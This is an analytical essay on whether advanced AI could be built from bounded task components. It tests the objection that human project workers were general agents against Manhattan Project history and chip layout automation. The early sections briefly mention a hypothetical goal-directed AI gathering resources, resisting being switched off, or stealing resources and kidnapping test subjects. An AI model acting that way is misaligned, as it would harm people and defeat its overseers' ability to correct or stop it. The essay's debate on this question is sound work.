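# The objection that human project workers are themselves general agents

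## What is the objection, and what argument does it answer?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety debates, the decomposition argument is that very capable AI need not be a dangerous agent. People have always carried out great engineering projects by splitting them into limited tasks. If limited AI systems could do those tasks, humanity could have the benefits of superhuman engineering without building a machine that pursues large aims of its own.

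One objection is that everyone who worked on these projects was a general agent, meaning someone or something that can learn and perform many kinds of task and acts on its own initiative toward goals. Even the most junior draughtsman had broad intelligence and an adult's knowledge of the world, and would usually speak up when a drawing looked wrong. The success of these projects may therefore be poor evidence about a project with no general agents.

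Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the picture of advanced AI behind this dispute, in which a single system is strongly goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome in the world. A very capable system of this kind would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both help with nearly any aim. Researchers call these intermediate aims "convergent instrumental subgoals". Both sides mostly accept that such a system would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone has to build one to get the engineering done.

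### The decomposition argument

Suppose a rocket company asks an engineer for a fuel valve. The job is a subtask, a piece of a project with a stated input (pressures, temperatures, flow rates), a stated output (a drawing and a tested part) and an end. The specification is the written statement of what the valve must deliver and under what conditions. The valve meets a pipe that another team designs at an interface, a point where the results of two subtasks must fit together. If the fuel turns out to damage the seal in cold weather, the engineer faces an exception, a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. Decomposition is splitting the project into subtasks that people can do separately and then combine. The integrator is the person or office, usually a chief engineer with a staff, that decomposes the project, settles the exceptions and fits the results together.

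Project Apollo employed 400,000 people at its peak and needed the support of over 20,000 firms and universities, according to figures in a 2021 debate between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An engineer working on a valve only had to care about the valve, or probably just the salary, and did not have to understand lunar orbits or care whether Americans reached the Moon.

The argument is that people finished the great projects by completing subtasks, none of which required a mind that grasped or pursued the whole project. A bounded component is an AI system that performs one subtask with limited time, resources and scope and pursues nothing beyond it. A skilled enough component could therefore do each subtask, and enough of these components, with some means of integrating them, could do the whole project.

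The argument depends almost entirely on the third of those sentences, which moves from the claim that a worker could do without a grasp of the project to the claim that a component could do without everything except skill at its piece. These claims are different, because an engineer who knows nothing about the mission still knows a great deal about other things.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thinks researchers were wrong to model advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker. He starts instead from how developers produce AI systems and what they use them for, which is to provide services such as translating a text, recognising a face or steering a car. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing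 Superintelligence*, gives the working definition of a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can be generally intelligent, even though there will always be tasks that no existing service covers, because creating a new service is also a task. When a new need comes up, a service that develops services trains a new system or assembles one from existing parts. The collection can then take on any task, even though no single service can, which is why Drexler calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. The model also allows for runaway progress without any single system rewriting itself. AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate one after another, and the improved tools speed up the next round.

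Drexler's most concrete example is engineering design. In the proposed architecture, one layer converses with clients and turns their words and sketches into informal concepts. A second layer turns those concepts into technical specifications and refines the objectives and constraints. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. A shared library stores results for reuse, and designs that pass screening are deployed, where experience with them informs later work. Drexler expects real systems to divide the labour further, because the methods for designing integrated circuits have little in common with those for aircraft structures. No component has the job of improving its own structure or steering the state of the world. A component that did something other than its task would waste effort, so the process that optimises and selects components would tend to remove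 it. Shah compares this to vehicle design, where engineers optimise a racecar for speed and a bus for passengers, and neither effort produces a generally capable vehicle.

Drexler applies the same argument to medical research. Soares, a critic of the services approach, had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody would develop "cure cancer" as one task for one system to learn. Research is divided into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating funds and reviewing proposals, with regulators and physicians taking part, and people could add AI systems to this work one part at a time.

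Drexler draws on three sorts of evidence for the claim that broad competence rests on narrower competences. The first is human organisations, such as Adam Smith's pin-makers and the modern corporation, where chemists and accountants learn and work in parallel because their fields overlap so little. The second is software engineering, where developers have for decades built large systems out of modules that interact through defined interfaces. The third is machine learning. In one translation system, a managing component passed fragments of each sentence to a few "experts" from a pool of thousands. These were small networks that began alike and specialised during training without anyone assigning them specialities.

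Shah finds much of this plausible but doubts the forecast. He takes the lesson of deep learning to be that a system trained end to end on a whole problem outperforms one assembled from parts people designed. So services may well come first, but a unified agent may outperform them once someone can build one. This doubt is about competitiveness, and one could hold it while granting that bounded components could have done the job.

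### Why nanotechnology is the usual test case

Molecular nanotechnology means building machines and materials with control over the position of individual atoms and molecules. It comes up often in this dispute, partly because Drexler wrote the field's founding books before turning to AI. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, sees a clear parallel in how Drexler came to advocate atomically precise manufacturing in place of self-replicating nanomachines, and now advocates services in place of self-improving agents. Peter McCluskey, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, made the same observation, that nanofactories took the "self-" out of self-replication and AI services take it out of recursive self-improvement.

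The more important reason is strategic. Yudkowsky has long argued that whoever first builds general AI must promptly use it to prevent less careful groups from destroying the world with theirs. On this view, unaided humans cannot do this, so it requires technology far beyond present engineering, and nanotechnology is the usual example. Nanotechnology is also the usual example of the threat. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay sceptical of the whole scenario, reports that Yudkowsky treats nanomachines that replicate on solar power as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do. Bounded components would therefore meet the need that supposedly forces people to build a dangerous agent if they could invent nanotechnology, but not if they could do only lesser work.

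In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before general AI arrived, but he would be surprised if one designed nanomachinery for protein-built factories to assemble. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem".

Nate Soares (2022) put the same doubt to Drexler as a dilemma. If a system is split into services, either the separate services lack the core of intelligence and achieve nothing that matters, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole safety problem. Drexler answered that systems Soares considers weak can still excel at time- and resource-bounded tasks, including engineering design, and could help build the physical basis of a stable defence. They roughly agree on how capable a system must be to matter, but disagree about which kinds of systems can be that capable.

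Nanotechnology is also a hard test because nobody has done it, so a component cannot succeed by reproducing what past engineers wrote down. The work would span chemistry, physics and computing and include a long series of experiments, any of which could produce results not covered by any specification. The test does not depend on whether the most ambitious designs are physically possible, which is disputed, because any project of similar size and novelty would raise the same question about its components.

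### The objection in premises

No single text states the objection in canonical form. A fair reconstruction runs as follows.

1. People completed the great engineering projects by decomposition, and most of them neither understood nor pursued the whole.
2. Every person who performed a subtask was a general agent.
3. Such a person brings general intelligence to the subtask, that is, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems of many kinds.
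4. The same person brings world knowledge: whatever they know beyond the instructions for the task.
5. They also bring initiative. They do useful things that nobody specified, such as noticing a gap, asking a question or improving a method.
6. Any of these may have contributed to the result, and the histories of the projects seldom include a worker who lacked them.
7. A bounded component may lack some or all of them.
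8. Therefore the success of past projects does not, by itself, establish that bounded components could have performed the subtasks.

"Generality" is a convenient shorthand for what premises 3 to 5 list, provided one remembers that it covers separable things.

Drexler's own text supplies the second premise. After laying out the design architecture, Drexler remarks that humans, "today's agents with general intelligence", organise design work in the same general way. The remark supports the claim that the structure is natural, but in making it Drexler also concedes that general agents fill every role in the only working example. Shah similarly notes in a summary that a human currently performs each subtask of AI research, and then expects automation to follow.

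The objector concedes the first premise, which separates this objection from a related one. Ngo also argued that many complex tasks are hard to split up. His example was writing the post itself, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. In the objection from general workers, the objector grants that decomposition worked very well but argues that the workers doing each part were themselves general agents.

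Premises 3 to 5 need separate treatment because they weaken the decomposition argument to different degrees. Drexler devotes a chapter to showing that a system can have broad world knowledge and still do a narrow task, such as translation. A very good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but the job is still to turn one string of text into another. If knowledge were all that workers added, the argument would survive with a small amendment requiring its components to have broad knowledge.

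General intelligence is harder to accommodate. Drexler defines it as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities and assigns it to the collection of services. The valve engineer with the failing seal personally has this ability. A component in the same position would have to send the problem elsewhere. How well that works depends on how many such problems there are and whether the component can recognise them.

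Initiative is the hardest trait to reconcile with the definition of a bounded component, because it means going beyond the stated task. A defender could reply that Drexler's list of tasks for advanced AI includes requesting clarifications, suggesting implementations and monitoring deployed systems, so a designer could write part of what looks like initiative into a specification. But asking about an ambiguity of a foreseen type is different from wandering over to the tank group because something about their schedule seems odd.

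### The dispute over precedents

The published discussion closest to this objection is a 2019 exchange between Ngo and Shah. Ngo proposed that expectations about advanced AI should start from the one known example of general intelligence, the human species, which consists of "agentlike individuals who pursue open-ended goals". This precedent seemed especially relevant if AI progress comes more from semi-random search with a great deal of computing power, similar to evolution, than from principled design.

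Shah answered that Drexler's model rests on a different precedent, how earlier technologies developed, and judged that precedent the stronger evidence. Ngo agreed that automating research would speed up AI development, but said the question was what AI would look like once it could do basically every human cognitive task. Ngo granted that no past technology had looked like a unified general agent, but added that none had looked like a distributed system able to do everything humans do either. Ngo concluded that the technological record favoured neither, and that the evolutionary precedent remained the most relevant. Shah disagreed and called the argument "reference class tennis" (each side keeps going back to its favoured comparison class), but allowed that the evolutionary precedent deserved some weight. They agreed that the answer depended on whether the tasks would decompose.

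Ngo's reply contains an early form of the objection. The past technologies Shah cites were developed by people, who are general agents, so his record doesn't show how development would have gone with less general workers. But the human precedent doesn't show that development requires general agents, either. A search finds what it selects for, and evolution selected for organisms that survived and reproduced. Drexler argues that these organisms need general life skills and agency directed at the world, whereas an engineered system needs to perform a specific task and can do without such agency. Employers hired general agents because no other kind of worker was available, so the generality of Apollo's engineers is no sign that the engineering required it.

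Hanson also defends the use of historical evidence, arguing that Drexler's critics too readily presume that past patterns of software and business will not apply to AI. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars today think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large, because smaller units are more efficient when the need for tight coordination is low enough. Beginners in software likewise overestimate how easily they can build a large system without internal structure. Hanson asks whether AI tasks come in big "lumps" that would be inefficient to break up, and sees no reason to discard the historical evidence.

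The objection from general workers affects Hanson's two kinds of evidence differently. Firms consist of people, so the literature on their size compares one arrangement of general agents with another. Software modules support Hanson better, because a sorting routine has no general intelligence or initiative, and large systems run on millions of such parts. But the programmers who wrote the modules, decided where the boundaries went and fixed the failures are general agents. Software therefore shows that parts without generality can run a complex system, but it is weaker evidence that such parts could design one.

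### How much a successful project can prove

The logic is easier to see with invented numbers. One hypothesis about a subtask is that it needed a worker with generality. The other is that the worker's generality was incidental and a skilled bounded component would have done as well. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%.

Now learn that the project succeeded. How likely was that on each hypothesis? If the subtask needed generality, the need was met, because a general agent had the job; say success was 90% likely. If generality was incidental, the worker had more than enough; say 90% again. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that generality was incidental:

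(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

Apollo's success leaves the odds unchanged. A hundred more successes of the same kind would also leave them unchanged, since each multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is one. Apollo's size makes no difference, because the change in the odds depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, and that ratio stays at or near one when the workforce doesn't vary in the relevant trait.

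A different observation could shift the odds. Imagine a plant where managers forbade every departure from a written procedure and enforced the rule, and where production nonetheless went well. Suppose this outcome was 60% likely if the workers' generality was incidental and only 20% likely if the work needed it. Then:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The plant's successful production raises the probability that generality was incidental from 50% to 75%. The plant is a real test because failure would have lowered that probability. The same assumptions would then have given likelihoods of 40% and 80%, and the probability would have fallen to about 33%.

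The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where part of a worker's generality was taken away. Employers have sometimes withheld knowledge, as the American atomic-bomb project did from much of its workforce during the Second World War. This bears on only some world knowledge, because a machine operator who doesn't know what the plant makes can still read a dial and reason about it. Employers have also withheld discretion by tying workers to a fixed procedure. This bears on initiative, though workers may keep using their judgement against the rules. Finally, employers have replaced workers with machines. A machine that does a subtask with no general ability is the strongest evidence, since it removes everything in premises 3 to 5 together. Even then, one has to check whether the machine took over the whole subtask or a simplified version whose exceptions still went to a person.

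### Strong and weak forms

The objection has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the record of great projects is no evidence about whether bounded components could have done the work. In the weak form, it is some evidence, but less than defenders of decomposition claim.

The strong form requires the two likelihoods to be exactly equal for every project in the record, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the integrators of some project relied heavily on written specifications and allowed little contact between teams. We would expect somewhat more trouble if its subtasks needed generality, so success might have been 80% likely in that case and 90% likely if generality was incidental. The project's success would then raise the probability that generality was incidental from 50% to about 53%. Ten independent projects like it would raise it to about 76%. The great projects were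 hardly independent, because they borrowed managers and methods from one another, and a shared reliance on workers' unrecorded good sense would affect all of them. Their successes would still provide some evidence, however, and a single clear case of withholding or replacement refutes the strong form for the subtask concerned.

The objection also limits what the objector can conclude. If the history of human projects doesn't show whether generality was needed, that history doesn't support the view that it was. An objector who wants to conclude that future AI components must be general agents therefore needs other grounds.

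The weak form is much easier to defend. Someone who holds it only has to give the historical evidence less weight, as almost anyone who accepts premises 2 and 6 should. How much less is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all work. A clerk who added columns of numbers in a fixed order probably used little generality on most days. The engineer with the leaking seal may have used a great deal on one afternoon, and the rocket's success may have depended on it.

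## Did the work still get done when workers were told nothing?

Some 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb. This makes it a kind of natural experiment, since no researcher could have arranged secrecy on that scale. If engineering subtasks depend on workers understanding the larger project, the work should have gone badly wherever managers hid its purpose. In one room a supervisor later lifted the secrecy, so we can also compare the work there before and after.

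Secrecy removed only part of the workers' generality. They didn't know the purpose of the job or the science behind it, and in some jobs they had no freedom to depart from instructions.

### Need to know

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, ran the project by "compartmentalization", which meant each worker learned only what the job required. *Security and Secrecy* (2014), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the rules. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Builders, metalworkers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists, who generally knew the goal, wore white ones.

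Kenneth Nichols, the colonel who oversaw the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gave two reasons for the policy in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in 1965. The first was that it was ordinary military practice. The second was that a good scientist in peacetime spends about half the working day keeping up with the field, and Nichols wanted the whole day spent on the job. Where silence might have made people curious, the project gave them a false purpose. Trainers at one plant taught the operators, in a formal classified lesson, that they were making a catalyst for aviation fuel.

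Some subtasks could be done from a specification, without knowledge of the project. The manufacturer Allis-Chalmers designed and built pumps from a description of the gas they had to move and the pressures at the inlet and outlet. British experts had said that nobody could do this in time, but Nichols could not remember any problem with it. Like the rocket company's fuel valve, this case suggests that people can design a part without knowing the purpose of the whole. But Allis-Chalmers gave the job to its engineers, so the case doesn't suggest that the work could be done without general intelligence.

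The compartments also depended on a few people who had access to several of them. Some scientists complained that secrecy was causing mistakes. Nichols, Groves and the chemist James Conant toured the sites, and when work at one site did not fit work at another, they decided who should meet to settle it. In the opening part of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Nichols says that he and Groves met about once a week, usually wherever the trouble was worst, and kept the right people in a room until they had a decision.

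Nichols also describes a mistake that the project caught only because someone was looking across the compartments. Oak Ridge was enriching uranium in several plants, and builders had already dug the hole for an extension to one of them, the gaseous diffusion plant. A. V. Peterson, who coordinated the plants, brought in charts every week showing how best to combine their output. One week Nichols told him the charts could not be right, because they implied that the project would get more enriched uranium without the extension. Peterson checked the charts, as did those responsible for the extension, who found that the charts were right and admitted that they had missed this. The project expanded the electromagnetic plant instead. The engineers working on the extension were competent, but they were focused on their own plant, and the extension was pointless because of how the plants worked together.

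The main exception to compartmentalization was Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed weekly colloquia and other open exchanges to solve difficult problems. Groves tolerated this as long as the discussions stayed within the laboratory, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial, but only one of many critical components.

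The exception limits what we can conclude from the natural experiment, because managers withheld knowledge where they expected the work to get done without it and shared it with the people who had to invent something. So the bomb's success is very weak evidence about whether uninformed people could have designed it. This limit matters for a project like nanotechnology, where the dispute is about the inventing. But Los Alamos also had routine work, and most of the people who did it had no white badge.

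### Arithmetic one row at a time

The bomb's designers had to predict how its core would move when explosives squeezed it inward from all sides. The equations had no simple solution, so people had to work out the answers numerically. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes how the laboratory organised this work. From the summer of 1943, the laboratory had a pool of "computers", people who did calculations on electromechanical desk calculators. They were at first the wives of technical staff and later members of the Women's Army Corps.

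Mary Frankel turned each problem into a sheet that a human computer could follow without knowing what it was for. Suppose the problem was to find the value halfway between two entries in a table, c = (a + b)/2. The first row of the sheet gave the place to look up *a* and had a space for its value. The second row did the same for *b*. The third row was an instruction to add them, with a space for the sum, and the last was an instruction to divide by two, with a space for the answer. Frankel had to write out every operation in this much detail. When an operation was complicated, one computer handed the work to another.

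In early 1944 the laboratory was waiting for IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting and which could add, multiply and sort. Stanley Frankel, Eldred Nelson and Naomi Livesay had written a program for them to calculate the implosion, and the laboratory wanted to test it before the machines came. The laboratory had women imitate the machines, each performing a single operation. One multiplied, another added, and another only cubed the number on an index card and passed the card to the next desk.

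In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave decades after helping with the test as a young physicist, Richard Feynman says they ran the cycle until they had removed the bugs. The line of desks was far faster than the old arrangement, in which each person did every step, and it reached the speed expected of the IBM machines. Archer writes that after the machines arrived in April, Feynman had the pool race them to check their results. The women kept pace for a couple of days and then tired. The machines finished the calculation in May and got the right answers.

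For the individual operations, this is about as clean as historical evidence gets. The human computers didn't need to know what the numbers meant and had no say in the method, and dividing the work more finely made them faster. A machine with no general ability then did the same operations at the same pace, and software later did the same for far more of the world's calculation. This refutes part of premise 6, the claim that any part of a worker's generality may have contributed to the result, because cubing a number on a card required no generality.

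But we can't extend this to the whole calculation. Frankel, Nelson and Livesay had already worked out what to calculate and in what order, and somebody had to find the bugs in their program. Neither account records who did. The women at the desks may have noticed absurd results without being asked to look for them, or the organisers may have caught everything themselves.

### Telling the operators what the numbers meant

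People had to run the machines. For each problem, an operator received a flow sheet listing the machines in order and a diagram for wiring a plugboard, the panel of cables that set what a machine did with each column of a card. The operator wired the board, fed in the deck and carried the output to the next machine. Even the halfway-value calculation took eleven listed steps on three machines, not counting moving the cards between them. For an implosion problem, operators had to carry the deck around the room repeatedly.

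Many of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of technically able recruits. Feynman recalls that nobody had told them anything. They punched holes for numbers they didn't understand, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and asked Oppenheimer to get the security officers' permission for a lecture on what the work was for. After the lecture, the operators knew that a higher pressure meant more energy released. By Feynman's account, they then worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. They finished nine problems in the next three months.

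Archer puts the earlier rate at less than one problem a month and counts twelve finished between April and July 1945. That is three a month, the same later rate that Feynman gives. Feynman's figures imply a ninefold improvement, while Archer's show only that it was more than threefold.

Archer attributes a major part of the gain to running several decks of cards at once. A single deck left most of the machines idle at any given moment, so the operators began sending a second and a third deck around behind the first, each in its own colour. Running three problems at once can at most triple the output. If the real improvement was only a little over threefold, overlapping the decks could account for nearly all of it. If Feynman's ninefold figure is right, another factor of three still needs explaining.

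Several things besides the lecture could explain the speedup. Stanley Frankel, who had been running the room, had become so fascinated by the machines that he spent his time making one print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Feynman replaced him in January 1945, and almost any attentive supervisor would have been an improvement. Faster multiplying machines had been in use since November 1944. The operators, who had all started with no experience of punched cards, had also had time to practise. The mathematician Richard Hamming joined to help with the programming, in April 1945 according to one passage in Archer and April 1944 according to another. The first test of the bomb was also due in July, which must have made everyone more focused.

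The timing of the April jump in output is weak evidence that Feynman's lecture caused it, because no one knows when he gave the lecture. Archer says only that it was "probably" in April, after a month in which the group completed nothing, and the date may itself be inferred from the output. If so, it can't also be evidence that the lecture worked. The group already had its new supervisor and new machines in March, but the lack of results that month doesn't rule them out as the cause of the jump. The group may have just started to overlap its problems, and each problem takes longer when it shares the machines. For the lecture's effect on the operators, Archer relies on the reminiscences of Feynman, who was the new supervisor.

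If the lecture did make a large difference, it could have done so simply by making people care. Soldiers who learn that their tedious job is part of the war may start working nights, and they can notice an idle machine without knowing that the numbers are pressures. On that reading, the operators already had the necessary intelligence and knowledge, and the lecture led them to take more initiative.

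At least one improvement seems to have come before the operators learned the purpose of their work. In May 1944, John Johnston, an IBM maintenance man whom the Army had drafted and sent to Los Alamos, suggested that the group use a faster multiplier he had seen in prototype at IBM. Nelson persuaded the company to build special multipliers, which arrived in November. Archer lists Johnston among the operators, so he probably had not yet learned what the work was for. He drew on a different kind of world knowledge, his memory of a machine from an earlier job, and he was willing to mention it, though a repairman's job description would not have asked for either.

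Understanding seems to have mattered more in a trick the operators devised shortly before the bomb test. The physicist Robert Christy wanted results for the final design within about a month. Feynman said this was impossible, then put the question to the operators on a blackboard, and they agreed to clear every other problem off the machines and try. Feynman's wife died during the work. When he came back after three days, he found white, blue and yellow decks going around. It looked as if the operators were running several problems at once, which they had agreed to stop doing, and when he objected they told him to get out.

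They were still working on one problem, and the extra decks were repairs. When a machine or a person made a mistake, the operators used to rerun the cards from that point. Then they noticed that a wrong number on one card spoiled only the nearby cards in the next cycle, and a few more in the cycle after that. So they kept the full deck of fifty running with its errors and separately ran a small deck of about ten cards covering the damaged stretch. The small deck moved faster, and when it caught up, they put the corrected cards into the main deck. When Feynman walked in, they had found a mistake in the repair deck and were repairing it with a smaller one, and they still finished on time.

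A person could discover this pattern by studying bad cards for long enough, but it would be easier to find, and much easier to trust, if they knew that the numbers described a disturbance spreading through solid material. However the operators found it, the flow sheet contained nothing about it, and they changed the method without asking the man in charge.

This supports the objection, within limits. The uninformed operators completed problems, though slowly, so their ignorance did not stop routine work. The better methods came from people who went beyond their instructions, whatever had prompted them. But these workers were unusually able. The soldiers' unit averaged 133 on the Army's general classification test, the highest of any unit, and one of the operators, John Kemeny, later co-invented the programming language BASIC. Their record shows what such people can add to a routine job, but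 it is a poor guide to what workers usually add.

### The calutron contest

A more famous story from the project seems to show the opposite, that workers do better when they don't ask why. It comes from Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. The plant's 1,152 machines, called calutrons, gave uranium atoms an electric charge and used a magnet to bend their paths into semicircles. The heavier atoms followed slightly wider curves, so the two kinds tended to land in different receivers.

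Young women from the surrounding area, many of them just out of high school, ran the machines. *The Calutron Girls*, Moore's blog post for the US National Archives, describes the work of Ruth Huddleston, who sat at a panel for eight hours at a time, adjusting knobs and switches to keep a needle within a narrow range. All she knew about the purpose was that it would help win the war. Physicists did this job at the University of California, Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented the calutron. Nichols had worried that the plant would need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates.

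The usual version of the contest comes from Nichols's memoir, *The Road to Trinity* (1987). Nichols compared the production figures and told Lawrence that the young women operators were outproducing his scientists. Lawrence replied that the scientists were experimenting with improvements. They agreed to a week-long production race, and the scientists lost. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes Nichols's explanation that the women "were trained like soldiers", whereas the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials.

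Nichols had told much the same story 22 years earlier, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. He doesn't mention a week or give figures there, but he draws the same contrast between operators and physicists. He says that if the needle drifted, an operator turned the knob as far as her instructions required and went back to her knitting, while a physicist turned the knob, wondered why the needle had moved and started fiddling. The early version makes it unlikely that Nichols invented the contest for his book. But both versions come from him, and he was responsible for the plant whose staffing the story defends.

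The retellings add little. Lantero (2018), in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, writes that when something went wrong, the operators alerted their supervisors, while the scientists tried to work out the cause, but he cites no source. According to Moore and the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the women beat a team at Berkeley. In Nichols's version, Lawrence brought about twenty people to Oak Ridge to start up each new unit. Moore takes her quotations from the encyclopedia, so the two are probably one source on this point as well. None of these accounts gives the amount of uranium either side produced.

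The comparison may also have been unfair. Lawrence's people ran each unit while it was new and handed it over once they had learned how to operate it, so the figures Nichols first noticed compared machines in different states. No one says whether the contest corrected for this. The two groups also differed in temperament and training. According to The Daily Beast's *The Girls of the Manhattan Project*, recruiters looked for rural high-school girls because they thought them "easy to instruct".

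Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at Oak Ridge, gives better support, and he doesn't mention a contest. He recalls that physicists would sometimes stop at a panel, say they could tune the machine a little better, and make it worse, until the operator had to take over and put it right. Nichols says the women won through obedience, but Rockwell (2007), in *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, thinks they had a feel for the machine, like a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old Model T with his fingertips.

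The two explanations differ on what could have replaced the operators. If Nichols is right, a fixed rule linking the needle to the knob would have done nearly as well. If Rockwell is right, the operators had picked up knowledge that was not in their instructions, and a replacement would have had to learn it too. That is still a narrow skill, tied to one kind of panel, and it included no knowledge of uranium on either account. I would not put any weight on the week or the margin of victory. But it is beyond reasonable doubt that people who didn't know what they were producing could keep ordinary production going for long stretches, since the plant did produce the uranium.

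The contest also measured only work that was already routine. The physicists' habit of asking why the needle had moved was a nuisance once a machine was running routinely, but the plant's instructions had come from that habit, because Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had found out how to run it. When a problem wasn't covered by the instructions, someone else took over. An operator could tell when to call for help without understanding the fault, because the needle would not go back where it belonged.

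### A hazard without a dial

Elsewhere at Oak Ridge, workers faced a danger that their instruments did not show. They were practising the chemistry of purifying uranium and learning to measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained. Los Alamos kept sending written instructions for the measurements, but according to Feynman, the workers never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè said the only way to fix this was for him to go and watch. The Army objected that this would break the rule against sharing information between sites, but eventually let him go.

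Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they meant to handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes and asked why not, Segrè asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The danger was that enough uranium-235 in one place would sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb required, some 20 kilograms by Feynman's recollection, and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. The Army did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium-235. Feynman says that in water, a tenth or even a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb would be enough to start a reaction whose radiation could kill everyone nearby.

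Oppenheimer had Segrè go through the whole plant and note where material would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large lot of boxes in one room but not another lot on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two lots could act as one. The remedies were fairly simple, which were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes a certain distance apart.

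A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without the physics. Feynman refused. He said that people could not follow such rules unless they understood how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and gave in. The staff at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

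This is the objector's best case from the project, but Feynman is the only witness, and he was a famous storyteller and is the hero of the story. His claim that rules alone would have failed was never tested, because the colonel backed down. The claim is still plausible. A rule about the distance between boxes doesn't cover what is on the other side of the wall, and a worker who knows what neutrons do can extend the rule to cases that whoever wrote it forgot.

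The episode more firmly shows a weakness in the idea of need to know. Somebody has to decide what each worker needs to know, and that person has to understand the work well enough to get it right. The officers who decided this at Oak Ridge did not know the fact about water, so they could not have put it in anyone's instructions. The workers were intelligent adults, but they could not have worked it out from what they knew. A calutron operator knew to call a supervisor about a stray needle, but the men with the container saw nothing they would have known to report.

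A defender of decomposition can reply that the workers lacked knowledge, which a bounded component can have. A component that knew neutron physics might do better than they did. That is a good answer for this hazard, but it leaves open whether the component would raise the matter. Segrè had come about the measurements, and nobody had asked him to inspect the handling of liquids. A component sent to correct the measurements, with all of Segrè's physics but no interest in anything outside its task, might have ignored the container.

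Feynman's return to Oak Ridge a few months later suggests that workers can have both knowledge and instructions and still miss a problem. Two engineers showed him blueprints for the new plant, which they had designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium accumulate. Feynman did not know whether one of the symbols meant a valve or a window. Too embarrassed to ask, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings, then told him that he was right and they had missed one. They already understood the hazard, but they rechecked that valve only because a visitor who could not read the drawings happened to ask about it.

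## Which subtasks were later handed to machines with no general ability?

Even the least informed workers on the Manhattan Project could reason, ask questions and notice things. A narrow machine can do none of this, and the strongest reply to the objection relies on cases where such a machine replaced the worker. If a narrow machine now does a subtask that a trained person used to do, the subtask never needed that person's general ability.

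The punched-card machines at Los Alamos showed that multiplication doesn't require general ability, but hardly anyone doubted that machines could multiply. A defender of decomposition needs examples from design work, where nobody can write down the steps to the answer in advance.

Chip layout has the longest record of being done by machines with no general ability. Protein design and DNA nanostructure design have shorter records, but they are the closest existing work to molecular nanotechnology.

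### Drawing chips by hand and by program

Chip layout is the job of deciding where each transistor in a circuit diagram goes on the silicon and where the wires run. In the 1970s people drew every transistor individually, each in its own shape, to pack them as tightly as possible. Federico Faggin, who designed the Z80 processor, once found that the last few transistors would not fit and had to erase three weeks of work, according to *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024). Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, put a layout designer's output at five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections. Lattin expected chips with 100,000 transistors by 1982, and calculated that one would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

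Intel first handed a large share of this work to software when designing the 386, a 1985 processor with about 275,000 transistors. The project had fallen behind schedule, and the team took the risk of automating the layout of most of the control logic. Layout has two steps. Placement takes a list of logic gates and their connections and gives each gate a position. Routing takes those positions and gives each wire a path. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer to either step, so programs search for good answers. The steps are also hard to separate, because nobody can judge a placement accurately until the wires are in, as *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022) points out.

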